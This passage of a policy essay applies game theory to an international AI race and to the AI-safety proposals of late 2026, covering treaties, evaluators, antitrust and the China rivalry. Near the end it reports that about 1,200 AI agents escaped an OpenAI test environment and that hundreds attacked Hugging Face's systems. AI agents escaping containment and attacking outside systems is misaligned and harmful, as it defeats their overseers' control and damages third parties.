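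A gesture can be more convincing if it requires a sacrifice. Suppose that at c = 3 one power publicly gives up s before the two choose. Without the sacrifice, it could guarantee itself at least 4 by accelerating. If it makes the sacrifice and then accelerates, it gets at most 6 − s, which is less than 4 when s is above 2. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if the power plans to restrain and expects restraint in return, which gives it 7 − s, and this exceeds 4 when s is below 3. A sacrifice between 2 and 3 should therefore persuade a rival that follows this reasoning, which game theorists call forward induction. At c = 1, no sacrifice works, because it would have to be above 2 to rule out cheating and below 1 to be worth making.

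In September, OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models while it improved safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. Both companies lost time against competitors, but OpenAI's pause followed a serious security failure. A company that needs to repair its own systems has a reason to pause regardless of what it expects rivals to do, so its pause is weaker evidence that it is willing to cooperate.

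### A signal that both sides follow

Aumann also described, in 1974, how an outside signal can coordinate players who don't trust each other's words. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal that recommends an action, and does best to follow it as long as the others follow theirs. For example, a driver with a green light goes because the drivers on the other road have a red one and would be foolish to ignore it. The coin toss between two common standards works the same way.

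In the race at c = 3, the two countries could agree to hold back from the day an independent panel announces that AI has crossed some danger line. The panel doesn't need the power to punish. Its announcement works if it makes each country at least two thirds sure that the other will hold back. At c = 1, no signal can produce restraint, because a country told to hold back does better by accelerating, whatever its rival has been told.

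Unlike a traffic light, such a panel has to be right about the danger it announces. If the powers suspected it of announcing danger when there was little, each would expect the other to ignore it. The panel would also need to make its announcement publicly, because a country told in private could not be sure that its rival had been told.

### A treaty that waits for both signatures

Suppose the two powers draft a treaty of mutual restraint that binds neither until both have signed. The table shows one power's payoff when c = 3, assuming both keep the treaty once it is in force.

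| | The other signs | The other doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 7 | 4 |
| **Don't sign** | 4 | 4 |

A power that signs alone can keep racing, so it gets 4, the same as if it had refused. Holding back alone would have given it 2. Signing therefore carries no risk, and it is worthwhile if there is any chance that the other power will sign too. Neither power signing is still an equilibrium, because a lone signature changes nothing. But Selten's test of rare mistakes, which couldn't separate restraint from racing, rules this equilibrium out, because signing is better if the other power might sign even by accident.

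Some risk remains after the treaty takes effect. Each power then gets 7 if both comply and 6 if it cheats on a partner that complies, so the treaty is self-enforcing. But signing doesn't prove that a power will comply, because one that planned to cheat would also have signed, hoping to get 6 instead of the 4 it gets when both race. Its partner could therefore still fear ending up with 2. Quick detection removes most of this fear. If the payoffs build up evenly over time and the victim of a breach can return to racing after a tenth of the period, the victim gets 3.8 instead of 2, and the cheater gets only 4.2. Complying is then the better choice for a power that is at least about 7% sure its partner will comply, instead of 67%.

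At c = 1, signing is just as safe but achieves nothing, because the two powers face the prisoner's dilemma again once the treaty is in force. Both cheat and get the same payoff of 6 they would have had without a treaty. A penalty of more than 1 for cheating would make mutual compliance stable, but the entry condition can't impose one.

Environmental treaties provide examples of both situations. Scott Barrett showed in 1994 that when cooperation would bring large gains, a treaty without an outside enforcer tends to attract few members or require little of them. His book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) contrasts two agreements with minimum participation clauses. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances needed 11 ratifications from parties that accounted for two thirds of world consumption. Its members also restricted trade in those substances with outsiders, so staying out became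 more costly as more countries joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 countries, including developed ones responsible for 55% of developed-country carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It met that condition without the United States and took effect in 2005, but the clause could not make members meet their targets. Kyoto had no effective penalties, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 instead of meeting its target.

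Negotiators also have to decide how many signatures a treaty needs to take effect. In RAND's game, the treaty must cover everyone able to accelerate, because one outsider is enough to cause the full danger. A lower threshold makes sense if each participant reduces the danger a little. Suppose that six countries can hold back, and that members keep a treaty once it takes effect. Each country that holds back lowers its own payoff by 2 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 0.8.

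| Signatures required | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | No outsiders |

If the treaty takes effect once three countries sign, a fourth wouldn't join, because it would give up 2 to gain only 0.8. Requiring all six to sign would leave every country better off if the treaty took effect, but any one of them could block it. If each country has an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all six sign is only 53%.

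### The proposals of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposes that AI companies slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and speed limits, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The joint limits could be checkpoints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains. A model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass specified tests before its developer went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turns the plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors.

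The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Six companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of these. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief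 calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

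| Proposal | What it makes prominent | Whom it binds | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators, and slowing without stopping | Anthropic and OpenAI, through their own promises to admit evaluators | Whether a company follows its stated practices |
| White House accord | Audits and oversight by the board | Six companies, without legal force | Whether an outside auditor finds that the controls work |
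| Paris Call | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Its signatories, without deadlines or common risk limits | Little, since it promises outside testing only "where appropriate" |
| UN call | A deadline of November 2027 | Nobody yet | Nothing until a framework exists |
| OpenAI's limits | A single measure of capability | Nobody yet | Very little, since the scores come from OpenAI's own code |

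Of these, OpenAI's proposal comes closest to offering a focal point in Schelling's sense, because it suggests one number for everyone to watch. That number is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

A prominent number can still be a poor limit. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, and that scores depend on how each company divides up text and which texts it uses. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but differ little in perplexity, according to OpenAI's own figures. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason in steps, so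 a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity doesn't measure. The dispute somewhat resembles the standards game, since both companies would gain from a common measure but each may prefer one on which its own models look safe. Anthropic made agreement easier by publishing figures on OpenAI's measure, but it didn't accept the measure as a limit.

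How fast a developer is advancing its AI is harder to check than whether a safety test exists. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from afar. The American–Soviet SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators would see more, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given them the full access they promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

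Amodei's commitment to evaluators and the accord both took effect unconditionally, and none of the proposals waits for enough parties to sign, as some treaties do. This is reasonable for steps that burden a company little, but a limit on speed is a heavy burden for whichever company adopts it first. A company could instead publish a limit that it would observe once certain named rivals accepted the same one. If the signatories expected each other to comply, this offer would impose no burden until the others joined.

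Companies already make less helpful conditional promises. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Like an entry condition, that rule protects OpenAI against being the only careful company. But it makes every safeguard depend on the least careful rival and offers that rival nothing in return for improving.

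### Antitrust law

American companies that agree to slow AI development together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction of output. If the agreement had no other purpose, it would be illegal per se, meaning a court would not weigh its benefits, and a safety motive probably wouldn't make it legal. Courts apply a more flexible test, the rule of reason, to restrictions that are part of a legitimate joint project. Companies that funded safety research together while each set its own timetable would be in a stronger legal position, but they would have no joint limit on speed.

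The law therefore discourages the promises that could coordinate a slowdown. It also makes conditional agreements risky again. Suppose two companies face the payoffs of the example game at c = 3, and signing exposes a company to legal costs of 0.5 even if its rival refuses. Signing is then worthwhile only if the rival is at least 17% likely to sign.

Embedded evaluators avoid the antitrust problem because each company can admit them on its own. Amodei asks for government mediation or an antitrust waiver for joint limits. Legislation would go further, since it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate and competitors would not need to reach an agreement. But legislation takes time, and existing antitrust exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

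### The fear of losing to China

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that at the signing, Trump said of the contest with China, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. He had already rejected Amodei's slowdown. If both governments believe this about second place, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering B, the value of coming second, from 2 to −4 raises d from 2 to 3.2, more than the shared danger at c = 3. No focal point or entry condition can then end the race.

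Slowing down might hurt the United States less than this fear suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy proven methods and train on similar data, so they would have less to follow if American companies slowed down. The analysis concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. In the example game, the country that holds back would then have a better chance of winning. If x rose from 0.3 to 0.4, d would fall from 2 to 1, which would halve the confidence that restraint requires.

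The estimate is less reassuring about a long slowdown, since a country that gives up part of its lead every year will eventually have none left. Amodei proposes slowing down while keeping the lead as large as possible through chip controls and stronger protection against copying. Those measures make an agreement with China harder to reach. In the race at c = 3, each power expects a payoff of 4. If a pact came with chip controls that cut China's chance of being first to 10%, mutual restraint would be worth only 3 to China, and it would refuse to sign even if it took the danger just as seriously. The pact would be worth joining only if China's chance were above 20%.

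China's response fits this picture. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader can end up pausing while the laggard sprints. In that model, convincing the laggard that a catastrophe would do serious harm ends the sprint, but cutting its supply of chips does not. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help convince China of that harm. He still supports export controls.

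A coalition of democracies could still reduce the danger if each member's restraint helped on its own, as in the example with six countries. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes require a wider body, and recommends a process in the UN General Assembly. That would bring in the countries outside the coalition, but it would also give more countries a chance to block or weaken the rules.

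### The suspicion of self-interest

Many people doubt that companies ask for rules out of public spirit. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily, then asks governments to impose them on its competitors. The article cites Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that gain from a ban on selling alcohol, bootleggers financially and Baptists morally. It argues that Anthropic plays both roles. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that heavy regulation would shut out newcomers, and that the evaluators have ties to Anthropic, which is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

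A rule can both protect an incumbent and reduce danger, so a company's motive for supporting it doesn't settle whether the rule is good. At c = 3, both players gain from restraint, so we would expect at least one of them to ask for it. The objection to the evaluators is more serious. An outside signal coordinates rivals only if each expects the others to act on it, and a company that believes an evaluator favours Anthropic will discount its reports. Governments could address this by choosing and paying evaluators themselves. They could also spare most newcomers by setting thresholds that apply only to the largest models.

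Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. As a test of sincerity, Thezvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he sees the situation as a stag hunt and lacks only confidence that the others would cooperate. If he would not, he wants to continue for other reasons, and better guarantees about China would not change his mind.

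### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress may become possible only after a disaster. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspectors with access to its models and training methods. A crisis would make inaction more damaging, force quick decisions and weaken those who usually block agreement. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules for banks. The paper doesn't call crises desirable, and it treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

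In the example game, a crisis could raise both governments' estimates of c. Because the crisis would be public, each government would also know that the other's estimate had risen, and both would have an obvious time to change course. But an increase in c from 1 to 3 would make restraint possible without making it safe. An accident might also reveal how powerful the technology is. If c rose to 5 while the value of winning rose from 12 to 22, restraint would require 80% confidence, more than when c is 3 and the value of winning is 12. And if each government blamed the other, they would not draw the same lesson from the crisis.

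The historical cases are suggestive, but most start from a crisis that produced new rules, so they can't show how often crises fail to do so. A disaster also isn't always necessary. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed the public but before scientists had firmly established the hole's cause.

Events since the paper came out provide a small test. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within three months OpenAI had paused some of its training, Amodei had published his plan and six companies had signed the accord. The incident clearly changed what company leaders were willing to say and, to a lesser extent, what they did. It did not persuade either government to accept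 a slowdown. It caused little damage, so a worse accident might have more effect, but a bad enough one would be the catastrophe that the rules are meant to prevent.

Wilkinson and colleagues' most useful advice is about how to prepare, and it applies whether or not a crisis comes. They find that responses work best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. They recommend ready-made treaty texts with agreed red lines, national AI institutes with a formal role in emergencies, and private channels between rival governments. A treaty text drafted in advance could also specify which countries must sign before it binds any of them, which would be hard to negotiate in the weeks after a disaster.
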